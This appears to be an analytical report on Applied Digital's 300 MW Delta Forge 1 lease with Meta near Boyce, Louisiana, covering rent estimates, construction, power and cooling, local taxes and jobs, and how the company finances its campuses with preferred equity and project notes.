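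Applied Digital would need about $21 billion of new investment-grade leases to reach 70% if the CoreWeave contracts stayed as they were. It would need just over $6 billion to bring CoreWeave's share below half, and the $7.5 billion lease at Delta Forge 1 was enough to do that alone.

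## The Delta Forge 1 lease of April 2026

Applied Digital broke ground at Delta Forge 1 in January 2026 without a tenant. On 8 April it still had no lease there, and MarketBeat reported that Cummins expected to sign one "in the near term" so that the campus could open in mid-2027. The company announced the lease on 23 April.

### What the two sides signed

In its release, Applied Digital described a single lease for 300 MW, worth about $7.5 billion. Data Center Frontier reports two leases, two buildings of 150 MW each, and three five-year renewal options for the tenant. Presumably each building has its own lease, so rent on each could start when that building opens, and Applied Digital could borrow against one building at a time.

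The rent averages $500 million a year, or $250 million per building. Applied Digital probably won't collect rent at that rate in mid-2027, because it expects only "initial operations" by then. The company called the 15-year term "estimated" without explaining why. The reason is probably that a lease runs from the handover of the building, and the handover dates aren't known yet.

The April release doesn't use the term take-or-pay, but in its July results, Applied Digital (2026) called a June lease with the same customer its third 15-year take-or-pay lease, so the Delta Forge 1 lease must be one of the first two.

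The release leaves out several terms that affect what the lease is worth: how the rent changes from year to year, what Applied Digital owes the tenant if a building is late, when the tenant may leave early, whether anyone guarantees the rent, and who pays for electricity. The company's annual report describes its leases only in general terms, and this one may differ.

The tenant very likely pays for electricity, as Applied Digital's other tenants generally do, because the lease would be a much worse deal for Applied Digital if it had to cover that bill out of a fixed rent. If the tenant ran all 300 MW around the clock, its computers would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $131 million, or about a quarter of the average rent, before any power for cooling.

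Each month of delay would cost Applied Digital about $21 million in average rent per building. If the lease term starts at handover, the tenant would still pay that rent at the end of the lease, but Applied Digital would owe interest on its construction debt in the meantime. Any penalty for the delay would be an additional cost.

The tenant can probably also leave if Applied Digital runs the site badly. On the July earnings call, transcribed in AllMind's *Q4 2026 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call*, Cummins said almost every contract he knew of gave customers this right. He was pleased with the service levels in his own company's contracts, but he didn't say how many failures would allow a tenant to leave.

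### How Meta's name came out

In March, before the lease was signed, Ralph Hennessy, who runs the England Airpark in central Louisiana, said that Applied Digital was in talks with a potential hyperscaler, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *It's official*. Quartz (2026) called the customer "undisclosed" in April, and the state's announcement of the project in May did not name the tenant.

The same customer then signed two more leases. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Inks $7.5B Lease for 300 MW at Polaris Forge 3* reported that the Delta Forge 1 hyperscaler had leased the new North Dakota campus, which should open in August 2027. On 8 June Applied Digital (2026) announced the 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2, in another southern state, but still did not name the customer.

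On 7 December 2026 Applied Digital told the US securities regulator that a project company, APLD ComputeCo 4, planned to sell $1.49 billion of senior secured notes to pay for a 150 MW building at Delta Forge 1. The filing identified the tenant as a subsidiary of Meta Platforms, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026). Applied Digital didn't explain why it named Meta after more than seven months of not doing so, but investors making a five-year loan against a building want to know who will pay the rent.

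Applied Digital has said repeatedly that one hyperscaler signed all three leases, so Meta should also be the customer at Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. That would put about $20.2 billion of rent and 810 MW with Meta. The December filing covers only Delta Forge 1, so identifying Meta as the customer at the other two campuses depends on Applied Digital's earlier statements.

It is less certain which building the notes will pay for. The filing ties Meta's subsidiary to the campus, but a lease there may not cover the building the notes will fund (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived*). In July, Cummins also mentioned advanced talks with an existing tenant about a third building at one of the two Delta Forge campuses. The December notes could be for one of the two buildings in the April deal or for an additional one.

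A more important gap is that neither secwatch.observer nor Second Order by TKN mentions a guarantee from Meta Platforms in its account of the filing. A parent company generally doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts unless it has agreed to. Applied Digital promised in December to put in whatever money the project company needs to finish the building. That protects the noteholders against the building going unfinished, but it doesn't secure the rent.

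The lease probably has a parent guarantee. Applied Digital calls the tenant "high investment-grade", which would mean little if the only company liable were a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Lenders asked for extra security from CoreWeave, a much weaker tenant, whose support for its leases at Polaris Forge 1 includes a $50 million letter of credit, Data Center Frontier reports. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. This one would cover about 25 days of average rent on CoreWeave's 400 MW, so a guarantee from a parent with real assets would be worth far more. But until someone publishes the lease or the guarantee, Meta's liability for the full $7.5 billion remains an assumption.

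### How the rent probably rises

An average of $500 million a year doesn't show what Meta will pay in any particular year, but the Polaris Forge 3 lease allows an estimate because it has the same tenant, capacity and base-term value. That lease totals $7.5 billion over 15 years and about $18.2 billion over 30.

Suppose the rent rises by the same percentage, g, every year for 30 years. Each year of the second half is then exactly 15 years later than its counterpart in the first half, so the second half must bring in (1 + g)^15 times as much:

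(1 + g)^15 = (18.2 − 7.5) ÷ 7.5 = 1.427

Solving this gives g of about 2.4% a year. The first year's rent, R, follows from the requirement that 15 rising payments add up to $7.5 billion:

R × ((1 + g)^15 − 1) ÷ g = $7.5 billion

The fraction comes to about 17.8, so R is about $421 million. Rent would then pass the $500 million average in the ninth year and reach $587 million in the fifteenth.

The same two totals would also fit a rent that stays flat for 15 years and jumps at renewal:

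| Year of the lease | Rent if it rises 2.4% a year | Rent if it jumps only at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $421 million | $500 million |
| 5 | $463 million | $500 million |
| 10 | $521 million | $500 million |
| 15 | $587 million | $500 million |
| 16, if the tenant renews | $601 million | $713 million |
| 30, if the tenant renews | $837 million | $713 million |

Both columns are inferences. Applied Digital's April release gives no yearly increase to compare them with, and the Delta Forge 1 lease may differ from the Polaris Forge 3 lease.

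Delta Forge 2 is a partial check. PTC's *Applied Digital signs 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2* (2026) gives $5.2 billion for the base term and about $12.7 billion with renewals, which implies 2.5% by the same calculation. Since Applied Digital rounds its totals, a rate of 2.4% would fit both leases. For all five campuses, Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Investor presentation summary* (2026) gives $36 billion for the base terms and $86 billion with renewals, which implies about 2.2% if every lease has 15 base years and 15 years of renewals.

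These checks make it likely that Applied Digital used one pricing pattern for all of Meta's leases. They can't rule out a one-time jump in rent, because jumps of 43% at one campus and 44% at another would produce the same totals. A steady increase is still the better guess, because small annual increases are common in long property leases, and a landlord would need an unusual reason to freeze the rent for 15 years and then raise it by more than 40%.

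If the rent does rise steadily, Applied Digital will collect less cash in the early years than it records as revenue. It must record fixed rent evenly over the lease, so it would report about $500 million in the first full year while Meta paid $421 million. Over the first five years, Meta would pay about $2.2 billion, while Applied Digital would record $2.5 billion. Lenders will care more about the $421 million, because interest is paid in cash and the company's debts are largest when the buildings are new.

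### Why Meta rents when it can build

Meta is leasing Delta Forge 1 in addition to building its own data center campus in Richland Parish, also in Louisiana. In July 2026 it confirmed an expansion of the Richland Parish project, now put at $50 billion, up from an initial $10 billion, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026).

Leasing also seems more expensive than building. 10/12 Industry Report puts the cost of the Louisiana campus at $3.6 billion, or $12 million per megawatt, the middle of the $11 million to $13 million range that an analyst cited on the July call. If Meta borrowed $3.6 billion to build the campus itself, and used the rent money to run the buildings and repay the loan over 15 years, it could afford an interest rate of roughly 7% to 9%. This assumes the rising rent schedule and running costs of between 9% and 17% of the rent. A company with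 Meta's credit can almost certainly borrow for less than that, and Meta would own the buildings at the end.

Meta mainly gains time in return for the extra cost. By April 2026 Applied Digital had the land and the power and had been building for three months, so Meta could expect its first space about 14 months after the announcement. If Meta had started from scratch, it would first have had to find a site with a large grid connection. Cummins said power and equipment supply were the two biggest limits on Applied Digital's growth. He said the company had reserved electrical and mechanical equipment several years ago, at one point enough for about 700 MW of critical IT load a year.

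Applied Digital has a short construction record, so a tenant in a hurry has little evidence for judging its schedule. Cummins said the first building at Polaris Forge 1 took about 24 months and the second under 12. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the company's announcements. Applied Digital described that building as under construction at the start of June 2025 and handed over the first half of it on 30 June 2026, almost 13 months later. That was still much faster than the first building and met Applied Digital's schedule, but Meta can't count on getting a building within 12 months.

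Leasing also spreads Meta's spending over time. Applied Digital has to raise the $3.6 billion, and Meta pays nothing for the buildings until they open, which leaves it more money for chips. Under US accounting rules, a tenant also doesn't record a lease as a liability until it takes over the space. But Meta has still committed to about $7.5 billion, and if demand for AI falls, a take-or-pay lease is hard to distinguish from a debt. In July 2026, Cummins estimated that US technology companies had about $850 billion in data center lease obligations, around three times as much as a year earlier.

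Finally, Meta can leave after 15 years if the buildings don't suit the chips of the early 2040s, while an owner would have to refit or sell them.

### What Applied Digital gains and gives up

Applied Digital's main gain from the lease is a contract it can borrow against. Lenders to Delta Forge 1 can look at 15 years of rent from a company far larger and richer than Applied Digital, instead of relying on a developer's optimism about demand for an empty building. On the July call, chief financial officer Saidal Mohmand contrasted this arrangement with "backstop" leases, in which a strong company guarantees a weaker tenant's rent. He said those guarantees often end after five years, and the landlord may then have to refinance its debt on the weaker tenant's credit alone. A direct lease with a hyperscaler avoids this problem as long as the parent company backs its subsidiary for the whole term.

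On the day it announced the lease, Applied Digital also said it expected two credit facilities of up to $300 million each. One was a revolving facility, which can pay for work on any campus. The other was a bridge loan for a building at Polaris Forge 1, where the tenant is CoreWeave, so Meta's rent would not repay it. Data Center Frontier treated the lease as the catalyst for both facilities. That is plausible for the revolving facility, but the bridge loan's link to the lease is less direct.

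Applied Digital accepted a lower rent in exchange for the stronger tenant. On the July call, Mike Grondahl, an analyst at Northland Securities, said investors had been asking why the three latest leases had lower yields than competitors' leases. Yield here means a building's yearly net operating income divided by its construction cost. At Delta Forge 1, the yield is about 10% in the first year and 12% on average over the base term, assuming the rising rent schedule, the $3.6 billion cost and the same running costs as before.

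Cummins answered that Applied Digital's rents were in the middle or toward the top of the range for leases of this size signed directly with this kind of customer, and that market rents had risen during the long negotiations. He didn't identify the competing leases, so outsiders can't check the first claim. The second claim has better evidence. The 18-year lease of November 2026 averages 20% more per megawatt than Delta Forge 1. Its longer term explains only part of the difference, because if both rents grow at 2.4% a year, the November lease still starts about 16% higher. At that starting rent, the Delta Forge 1 lease would have been worth about $1.2 billion more.

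The timing may also have weakened Applied Digital's bargaining position. It was paying to build a campus that had no tenant, and its chief executive had said publicly that he needed a lease soon. Meta had its own construction under way and could wait. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether this affected the price.

Judging by Applied Digital's earlier deals, cheaper borrowing offsets only a small part of the lower rent. In 2026 the company borrowed at 6.75% for Polaris Forge 2, which has an investment-grade tenant, and at 7% for a CoreWeave building at Polaris Forge 1. Each campus carries a little under $11 million of this debt per megawatt, so the quarter-point difference saves about $27,000 per megawatt a year. CoreWeave pays about $167,000 more per megawatt in average rent. The comparison understates how much a stronger tenant can reduce borrowing costs, because CoreWeave added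 guarantees to get Applied Digital the 7% rate, and the company's first notes for Polaris Forge 1 cost 9.25%. Even so, the case for accepting Meta's lower rent depends mostly on Meta being more likely to keep paying.

Cummins said Applied Digital had deliberately avoided leases with the largest AI model companies because he couldn't tell which of them would stay ahead. OpenAI had led a year earlier, he said, followed by Google and then Anthropic. Meta also develops AI models, but it earns most of its money from advertising and could pay the rent even if its models fell behind. Cummins also said data center businesses tend to sell for 20 to 25 times their NOI. On that basis, Delta Forge 1, with roughly $350 million to $380 million of NOI in its first full year, would be worth at least $7 billion, about twice its cost.

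At that valuation, a buyer would pay 20 to 25 times NOI for a first-year return of 4% to 5%, which is lower than the interest rate Applied Digital pays on its own notes. A buyer might accept that return for a finished building with a reliable tenant and rising rent, especially if interest rates fell, but the company can't treat that valuation as money already earned.

The long lease term has drawbacks for Applied Digital. If inflation averaged 3%, a rent rising by 2.4% a year would buy about 8% less in the fifteenth year than in the first. The renewal options also favor Meta. If their rents are fixed in advance, Meta will renew when market rents are higher and leave or bargain when they are lower. Assuming the lease follows the pattern of Polaris Forge 3, Applied Digital would then receive the full $18.2 billion only if it could have charged another tenant at least as much.

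## Building a campus: Boyce, Louisiana, from December 2025

Applied Digital bought the land for Delta Forge 1 in December 2025, about four months before it announced a tenant. It paid $26.9 million for 672 acres beside Interstate 49 near Boyce, a small town in central Louisiana, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026). That is about $40,000 an acre for land that Rapides Parish, the equivalent of a county, had taxed as vacant farmland.

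The company announced on 22 January 2026 that it had broken ground, but would say only that the campus was in a southern state. According to Tom's Hardware, Cummins told The Register that the town wasn't ready for national media attention and added, "We're not trying to hide anything." That may be true, but withholding the location also spared the company an early argument like the one in Harwood. By mid-March, however, *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana’s next big data center project?* (Lowe, 2026) had outlined the plan using public records and job listings, and drivers on the interstate could see a large white construction tent.

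In February, weeks after Applied Digital announced its groundbreaking, the England Authority, the parish's economic development district, created a special district covering the site. Before the vote, Chris Masingill, who runs the regional development organization Louisiana Central, told the authority's board that no agreement was in place and that the site was only a prospect.

The lease followed on 23 April. On 26 May state officials formally announced the $3.6 billion campus and held a second, ceremonial groundbreaking.

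Sources give three different sizes for the campus. The whole purchase is 672 acres, which Chowdhry rounds to 670. In January, Applied Digital described two buildings on "more than 500 acres". In May, Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* put the same two buildings on about 300 acres. The 300 acres is probably the part the company will develop first, and "more than 500" may be an earlier layout or a loose description of the whole site. If so, about 370 acres remain. At the density of the first two buildings, they would hold roughly another 370 MW, so the expansion Applied Digital has mentioned for 2028 and beyond would depend more on power than on land.

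### Building before the tenant signs

Applied Digital built at the site for three months without a signed tenant. The land was a small part of the risk, since it made up less than 1% of the campus's cost and another tenant could have used a leveled site. The risk grows once foundations, steel and equipment go in, because the company can recover their cost only through rent. Without a lease, it would have had to pay to hold an unfinished campus and would have struggled to borrow the rest of the $3.6 billion.

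Equipment lead times explain much of the hurry. Critical equipment can take up to 96 weeks to arrive, according to Quartr's summary of a company presentation. Items with the longest wait would have had to be ordered by late August 2025 to arrive by the start of July 2027, and Applied Digital had not yet bought the land by then. If it had waited for the April lease to order them, they could have arrived as late as February 2028. The company had reserved equipment years earlier and so could report no obvious delays on its own projects in October 2025, according to StatementDog's *Applied Digital Corp (APLD) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language account of the earnings call.

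Those reservations are less risky than they look because Applied Digital uses a standard building and could send transformers meant for Boyce to another campus. The company also says that every major hyperscaler has approved its designs, which would make a tenant less likely to demand expensive changes. Neither protection helps much if demand falls everywhere and several campuses need tenants at the same time.

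A lease can also take longer than the developer hopes. In October 2025 the company told investors that a deal takes about 90 to 120 days. At Delta Forge 1, talks were already under way when the company announced the groundbreaking, and the lease came 91 days later. In April, John Todaro, an analyst at Needham, asked whether difficult negotiations were slowing the company down. According to StockStory (2026), Cummins replied that conditions at each site, especially utilities' requirements, can extend the process.

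Applied Digital appears to plan to keep starting development before it signs a lease. The revolving credit facility it announced alongside the Delta Forge 1 lease was to fund "pre-lease and post-lease development", according to JSA, the company's public relations firm.

### From bare land to ready for service

A data center project first needs power from the grid. After its load studies, the utility signs an electric service agreement that sets how much power the customer can draw and on what terms. At Boyce, Ralph Hennessy of the England Airpark told Lowe in March that Applied Digital and the local utility, Cleco, had "got power worked out". A lease can also come before the final power agreement. Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Secures Power Deal With MDU Resources*, reported a final agreement for a 430 MW campus in North Dakota only in late June 2026. That campus is almost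 certainly Polaris Forge 3, which the tenant had leased by the end of May.

The campus then needs a substation. Transmission lines carry electricity at very high voltage to limit losses, and the substation's transformers lower the voltage to a level the site's equipment can handle. Large transformers and switchgear are among the slowest items to obtain. Switchgear consists of the heavy circuit breakers and controls that route power and cut it off when something fails.

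While the utility prepares the connection, crews level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell, which consists of the frame, walls and roof. Applied Digital uses modular construction, in which factories assemble blocks of equipment that crews then connect on site. The factories can work while crews are still preparing the ground. Electricians install the smaller transformers, batteries and distribution lines inside the shell, and other crews fit the pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers.

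In the last stage of construction, engineers test each machine on its own and then run the building as a whole, usually with load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. They also cut the grid supply to check whether the batteries last until the generators start. A fault at this stage can delay the handover even though the building looks finished.

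Handing over a building in phases, as Applied Digital did at Polaris Forge 1, lets the tenant use part of it while work continues on the rest. The company quotes 14 to 18 months for its standard 150 MW building, according to Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026). That range can't include the wait for the slowest equipment, which is 96 weeks, or about 22 months. Eighteen months from 22 January 2026 is late July 2027, so the mid-2027 target at Boyce is already near the upper end of the range.

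### What closed-loop cooling saves

At the February meeting, residents asked how much water the campus would use. Hennessy said demand would be modest because the cooling system recirculates its coolant. His explanation is technically sound for water used on the site.

Data Centre Magazine's *Applied Digital to Build 280MW AI Campus in North Dakota* describes the cooling system at Polaris Forge 1 as closed-loop, waterless and direct-to-chip, and Louisiana Economic Development says Boyce will also have a closed loop. The warmed liquid flows from the chips to outdoor coolers, where fans blow air across the pipes, and then flows back. "Waterless" is slightly misleading because the liquid in such loops is usually water with additives. The operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally.

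A closed loop avoids almost all the water use of the evaporative towers that cool many other data centers. Each liter that evaporates in a tower carries off about 2.4 megajoules of heat and has to be replaced. Removing 300 MW of heat this way would take about 125 liters a second, or nearly 11 million liters (2.9 million US gallons) a day.

A closed cooling system does not save electricity and may use more. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which a fan blowing dry air cannot do. On hot days a closed system may therefore need chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Liquid cooling reduces this need because fairly warm liquid can still cool processors. But Applied Digital's standard design also includes air cooling, and air-cooled equipment needs cooler conditions.

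Quartr's summary lists a favorable climate for free cooling (cooling with outdoor air instead of chillers) as an advantage of both North Dakota and Louisiana. This is true of North Dakota, but free cooling can work for only part of the year in central Louisiana, where summer afternoons commonly exceed 32°C (90°F).

Power plants that run on steam usually evaporate some water for cooling, so a campus that uses extra electricity to save water on site moves part of the consumption elsewhere. Hennessy's answer covered the local water supply but not the water used by power plants.

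### Electricity at Boyce and in the Dakotas

Cleco will supply the power, and its chief executive, Bill Fontenot, called the campus the largest economic development opportunity in the utility's more than 90-year history. Biz New Orleans' *Applied Digital Plans $3.6B AI Campus in Rapides Parish* describes an initial load of 300 MW, which matches the critical IT load. The whole site could draw up to 430 MW. Muller (2026), in *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish*, compares 300 MW with the summer peak demand of 200,000 homes. On the same basis, 430 MW would equal the demand of about 287,000 homes.

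Residents also worried that the campus would raise their electricity bills. In May, Cleco said that Applied Digital would pay for the infrastructure needed to serve the campus, including grid upgrades. Governor Jeff Landry added that Louisiana remained committed to the principles of President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

As in Harwood, it is unclear what will happen to the price of power. Muller noted in May that neither officials nor the utility, Cleco, had mentioned plans for a new power plant. If Cleco has to build one or buy expensive power, the effect on other customers will depend on how the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state regulator, divides the cost between them and Applied Digital.

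Applied Digital said in July that it was working with Base Electron, an independent power producer, and regional utilities to develop about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired generation in the Dakotas. It owns about 10% of Base Electron, which has engaged Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of power plant equipment. The plants would be "front-of-the-meter", meaning they would feed the public grid rather than connect directly to a data center.

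At the ratio of utility power to critical IT load planned for Boyce, 1.2 GW would support about 840 MW of tenants' computers, close to the 900 MW that Applied Digital has leased across its three North Dakota campuses. This comparison only shows scale, because plants on the public grid serve everyone connected to it. The plants could make it easier for utilities to approve more data centers in the region, but they would do little for Boyce, about a thousand miles to the south.

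The plants are also unlikely to be ready in time for the buildings due in 2027, since new generation projects take several years, according to Quartr's summary. Applied Digital has a financial interest in both the contractor and the developer. Its warrant to buy Babcock & Wilcox shares gained $89.2 million in value during fiscal 2026, and its stake in Base Electron gained $2.0 million. The warrant gain depends on Babcock & Wilcox's share price and is weak evidence of progress on the plants.

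### Taxes and jobs

Under Act 730, a 2024 Louisiana law, Applied Digital qualified for an exemption from state and local sales tax on eligible data center equipment. These taxes commonly total about 10%, so the exemption would save roughly $100 million on each $1 billion of eligible purchases. The saving would be much larger if the exemption also covers the tenant's chips and servers, which usually cost more than the building around them.

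In February, the England Authority created a special district, Subdistrict No. 4. Lowe says the district lets officials issue bonds to pay for infrastructure and negotiate a payment in lieu of taxes, under which a developer makes agreed annual payments instead of paying the full property tax.

Hennessy said in March that negotiations with local officials would follow an agreement with a tenant, and the timing is consistent with that. The district authorized a term sheet for such payments on 23 April, the day Applied Digital announced the lease, according to Hoodline's *Tiny Boyce Snags $3.6 Billion AI Factory Campus for Central Louisiana* (2026). The terms still needed a final agreement.

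The size of the payments is uncertain. Hennessy pointed to West Feliciana Parish, which expects $90 million a year for 30 years from a $10 billion data center that Hut 8 is building there. The parish government, school board and sheriff's office will share the money equally. Hennessy called the plan at Boyce "a very similar concept". Scaled to a $3.6 billion campus, the same deal would pay about $32 million a year.

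The tax on the land gives a rough idea of the full tax on the campus. After the sale, the parish revalued the empty site from $257,350 to $25.3 million, which raised the estimated annual tax from about $3,900 to about $300,000, or 1.2% of the value. At that rate, a $3.6 billion campus would owe about $43 million a year at first. The actual tax would probably be higher, because Louisiana assesses business buildings and equipment at a larger share of their value than land. A payment of $32 million would therefore be a substantial discount, but still more than a hundred times the estimated tax on the empty land.

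Supporters of the project talk mostly about jobs. Landry said the outmigration that had troubled the area for 40 years would stop, Louisiana Radio Network (2026) reported, and a speaker quoted in The Center Square's *Central Louisiana lands $3.6B data center* (2026) blamed missed economic opportunities for the region's "abject poverty". The promised numbers changed between March and May:

| | Rapides Parish Journal, March 2026 | State announcement, May 2026 |
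|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | 1,500 | More than 1,000 at the peak |
| Permanent jobs | 200 | 200 |
| Average pay | $65,000 | 150% of the state average, about $90,000 |
| Indirect jobs | Not given | 218, by the state's estimate |

The construction figures may be compatible, since 1,500 people could work on the site over the whole project without all being there at once. The difference in pay is harder to explain, and for 200 people it means a yearly payroll of either $13 million or $18 million. The campus would cost $18 million per permanent job, so over the long run the parish's gain may depend as much on the tax agreement as on wages.

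### One design, one team

Cummins calls the company's approach a "franchise model", in which it reproduces a core team of designers, builders and operators at each campus. The team works from a standard 150 MW building. Repetition should let engineers solve a problem once, suppliers make the same parts in quantity, and crews build faster with practice.

In July 2025, Applied Digital gave investors a timetable for Polaris Forge 1, recorded in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Applied Digital Corp Earnings Call*. CRN's *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand* reported that the first capacity at Polaris Forge 2 would open in 2026.

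| Building or campus | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, first building, 100 MW | Last quarter of 2025 | Fully open on 24 November 2025 |
| Polaris Forge 1, second building, 150 MW | Mid-2026 | 75 MW on 30 June 2026, the other 75 MW by early October |
| Polaris Forge 1, third building, 150 MW | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Polaris Forge 2, 200 MW | From 2026, in full by 2027 | Final date not yet due |
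| Delta Forge 1, first operations | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

The first building opened on time, but Applied Digital gave the opening date only a few months ahead, 21 months into construction, so the forecast wasn't very hard to meet.

The second building is a better test, and the result is mixed. The company says the first half came online on schedule. The July 2025 timetable had the whole building coming online in mid-2026, but Moadel (2026) reported in *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online* that the other half followed around the start of October. By that timetable, half the building was about three months late. The lease may have set later dates for the second phase, in which case the tenant would have had no grounds for complaint. Still, crews needed at least 16 months to finish the building, toward the slow end of the company's range.

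The claim about repeating the team at new sites has barely been tested. Of the 1,410 MW Applied Digital had leased by June 2026, it had announced delivery of 250 MW by early October, all at Polaris Forge 1. In April the company said work at Polaris Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 2 was on time and on budget, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Digital Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But a new campus needs local electricians and pipefitters as well as a core team, and in Louisiana the company has to compete for them with Meta, Amazon and Hut 8, which are all developing larger projects there.

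The pace of work has picked up. Applied Digital's capital spending reached about $2.07 billion from June to August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). At the cost per megawatt planned for Boyce, spending at that rate would build about 170 MW every three months.

In July, Applied Digital said only that Delta Forge 1 was among several campuses "in various stages of construction". Chowdhry's directory lists the first building as under construction and due in 2027, and the second as planned for 2028. The 2028 date may be the directory's own estimate, since Applied Digital's target of mid-2027 covers only initial operations. If the first building opens in two phases three months apart, as the second one at Ellendale did, its full 150 MW would be ready around autumn 2027. The other half of the rent would not start until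 the second building was ready.

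## How the campuses are financed, 2025 to December 2026

Applied Digital has to pay for a building a year or more before a tenant pays rent on it, and its existing businesses can cover only a small part of the cost. In fiscal 2026 its operations generated $89.7 million in cash, while its capital spending was $2.87 billion, Scott reports. It borrowed most of the difference. Its debt was about $690 million at the end of May 2025 and $2.7 billion at the end of February 2026, according to the balance sheet on the data site Equibles. By 31 August 2026 the debt had reached $6.4 billion.

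Applied Digital finances a campus in stages, starting with its own cash and a general credit line. Macquarie invests next, and a bridge loan may fund a few weeks or months of work. Finally, a project company sells notes, which pay for most of the construction. Repayment is roughly in reverse order, with noteholders first, Macquarie next and Applied Digital's common shareholders last.

### The parent company's own money

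The first costs of a campus are land, utility studies and deposits on equipment. Few lenders will lend much against land without a tenant, so the parent company pays these costs itself. Around the time it broke ground at Delta Forge 1, Applied Digital also arranged a $100 million financing facility with Macquarie Equipment Capital for early-stage development.

In the spring of 2026, Applied Digital added a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. Goldman Sachs arranged the facility, which runs to May 2029. The limit was $550 million, compared with the $300 million the company had expected in April. Lenders had committed $350 million of that. The other $200 million was an "accordion", an amount lenders may add later but have not promised. Applied Digital reported that the committed amount had grown to $430 million by late July.

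At the $12 million per megawatt planned for Delta Forge 1, the revolving facility's $430 million would pay for about 36 MW. That is enough to begin construction on several campuses, but too little to complete any of them.

### Macquarie's preferred equity

Macquarie's agreement with Applied Digital allows for up to $5 billion of preferred equity, which ranks behind a company's debts and ahead of its common shares and usually earns a fixed dividend. In April 2026 MarketBeat put the amount available for future projects at $4.1 billion, which implies that the first $900 million was for Ellendale. Applied Digital can't count the unused part of the $5 billion as cash.

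The investment is in a subsidiary holding company, APLD HPC TopCo 2, rather than in the listed company. Applied Digital's accounts show that an outside investor, evidently Macquarie, holds both preferred and common units in it. The preferred units earn the dividend, and the common units carry a share of whatever value remains after that. Macquarie is therefore paid before Applied Digital's shareholders and then shares the remaining value with them.

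Preferred dividends came to $60.1 million from June to August 2026, according to Scott. That would be nearly 27% a year on an investment of $900 million, which isn't plausible, so Macquarie had probably put in more by then. At an annual rate of 10% to 15%, the dividends imply about $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion of preferred equity.

Applied Digital paid these dividends in kind, adding them to what it owes the investor instead of paying cash. This saves cash while the buildings are under construction and earning nothing, but the investor's claim compounds. At an assumed 12% a year, added quarterly, $1 billion of preferred equity grows to about $1.8 billion in five years, all of which ranks ahead of the common shareholders.

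Applied Digital classifies this investment as temporary equity, a category between debt and shareholders' equity, because it may have to buy the investment back. The $6.4 billion debt figure excludes it. Noteholders can treat the investment as a cushion against losses, because Macquarie and Applied Digital would lose money on a failed project first.

### How a bridge loan and project notes work

In the spring of 2026 Applied Digital took a $300 million bridge loan, led by Goldman Sachs, to fund a building at Polaris Forge 1 until it could sell notes. It repaid the loan in June with money from the note sale. If the market for notes weakens before a bridge loan falls due, the borrower may have to accept whatever rate investors demand.

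A project company issues the notes. It is a subsidiary that owns one building or campus and borrows against it. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent at Ellendale, holders of the Ellendale notes could seize the buildings there but not the ones in Harwood. This structure also limits the parent company's loss to the money it has put into the project, plus anything it has guaranteed.

Noteholders have three main protections. One is first-priority liens, which are legal claims that let them take and sell the project's assets before other creditors if the project company defaults. For the proposed Delta Forge 1 notes, secwatch.observer lists three guarantors below the issuer, one of which, judging by its name, owns the land. The parent also pledges its ownership of the issuer, so noteholders could take over the whole project company, including its lease and permits, instead of selling its equipment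 piece by piece.

Reserve accounts are the second protection. An unfinished building earns no rent, so the project company sets aside part of the borrowed money to pay the noteholders during construction. At the end of November 2025, shortly after its first note sale, Applied Digital held $382 million in restricted cash. Of this, $23.5 million backed letters of credit and the rest was debt service reserves. Those reserves equaled about 15% of the $2.35 billion of notes and could pay roughly 20 months of interest. They are expensive because the company pays interest on the money it borrowed to fund them.

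The third is a completion guarantee. Applied Digital promises to give the project company whatever it needs to finish the building on time, so Applied Digital bears any overrun. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Targets $2.15B Bond Sale for North Dakota AI Data Center* (2026) describes such a guarantee for Polaris Forge 2. Applied Digital has made the same promise for a 150 MW building at Polaris Forge 1 and the 150 MW building at Delta Forge 1.

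These guarantees offer less protection together than each appears to offer alone. The three projects total 500 MW, or about $6 billion of construction at $12 million per megawatt. A 10% overrun on all of them would cost $600 million, more than the committed credit line. A shortage of electricians or transformers could easily delay several sites at once. The parent could still raise money by selling shares, though it might have to sell them when their price is low.

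### Three sets of notes, November 2025 to June 2026

The notes pay a fixed rate of interest, called the coupon, on their face value. Investors who buy them for less than face value earn a return, or yield, higher than the coupon. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Applied Digital, gives an issue price of 97% of face value for the first notes, so the project company received about $2.28 billion and has to repay $2.35 billion.

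| Notes | What they pay for | Coupon and price | Yield to maturity | Interest per year | Notes per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 billion, sold November 2025, due 2030 | Polaris Forge 1, first two AI buildings, 250 MW | 9.25%, sold at 97 | 10.0% | $217 million | $9.4 million |
| $2.15 billion, announced March 2026, due 2031 | Polaris Forge 2, 200 MW | 6.75%, sold at 98 | 7.2% | $145 million | $10.8 million |
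| $1.59 billion, sold June 2026, due 2031 | Polaris Forge 1, third AI building, 150 MW | 7%, sold at face value | 7.0% | $111 million | $10.6 million |

The yields assume five years to maturity and interest payments twice a year.

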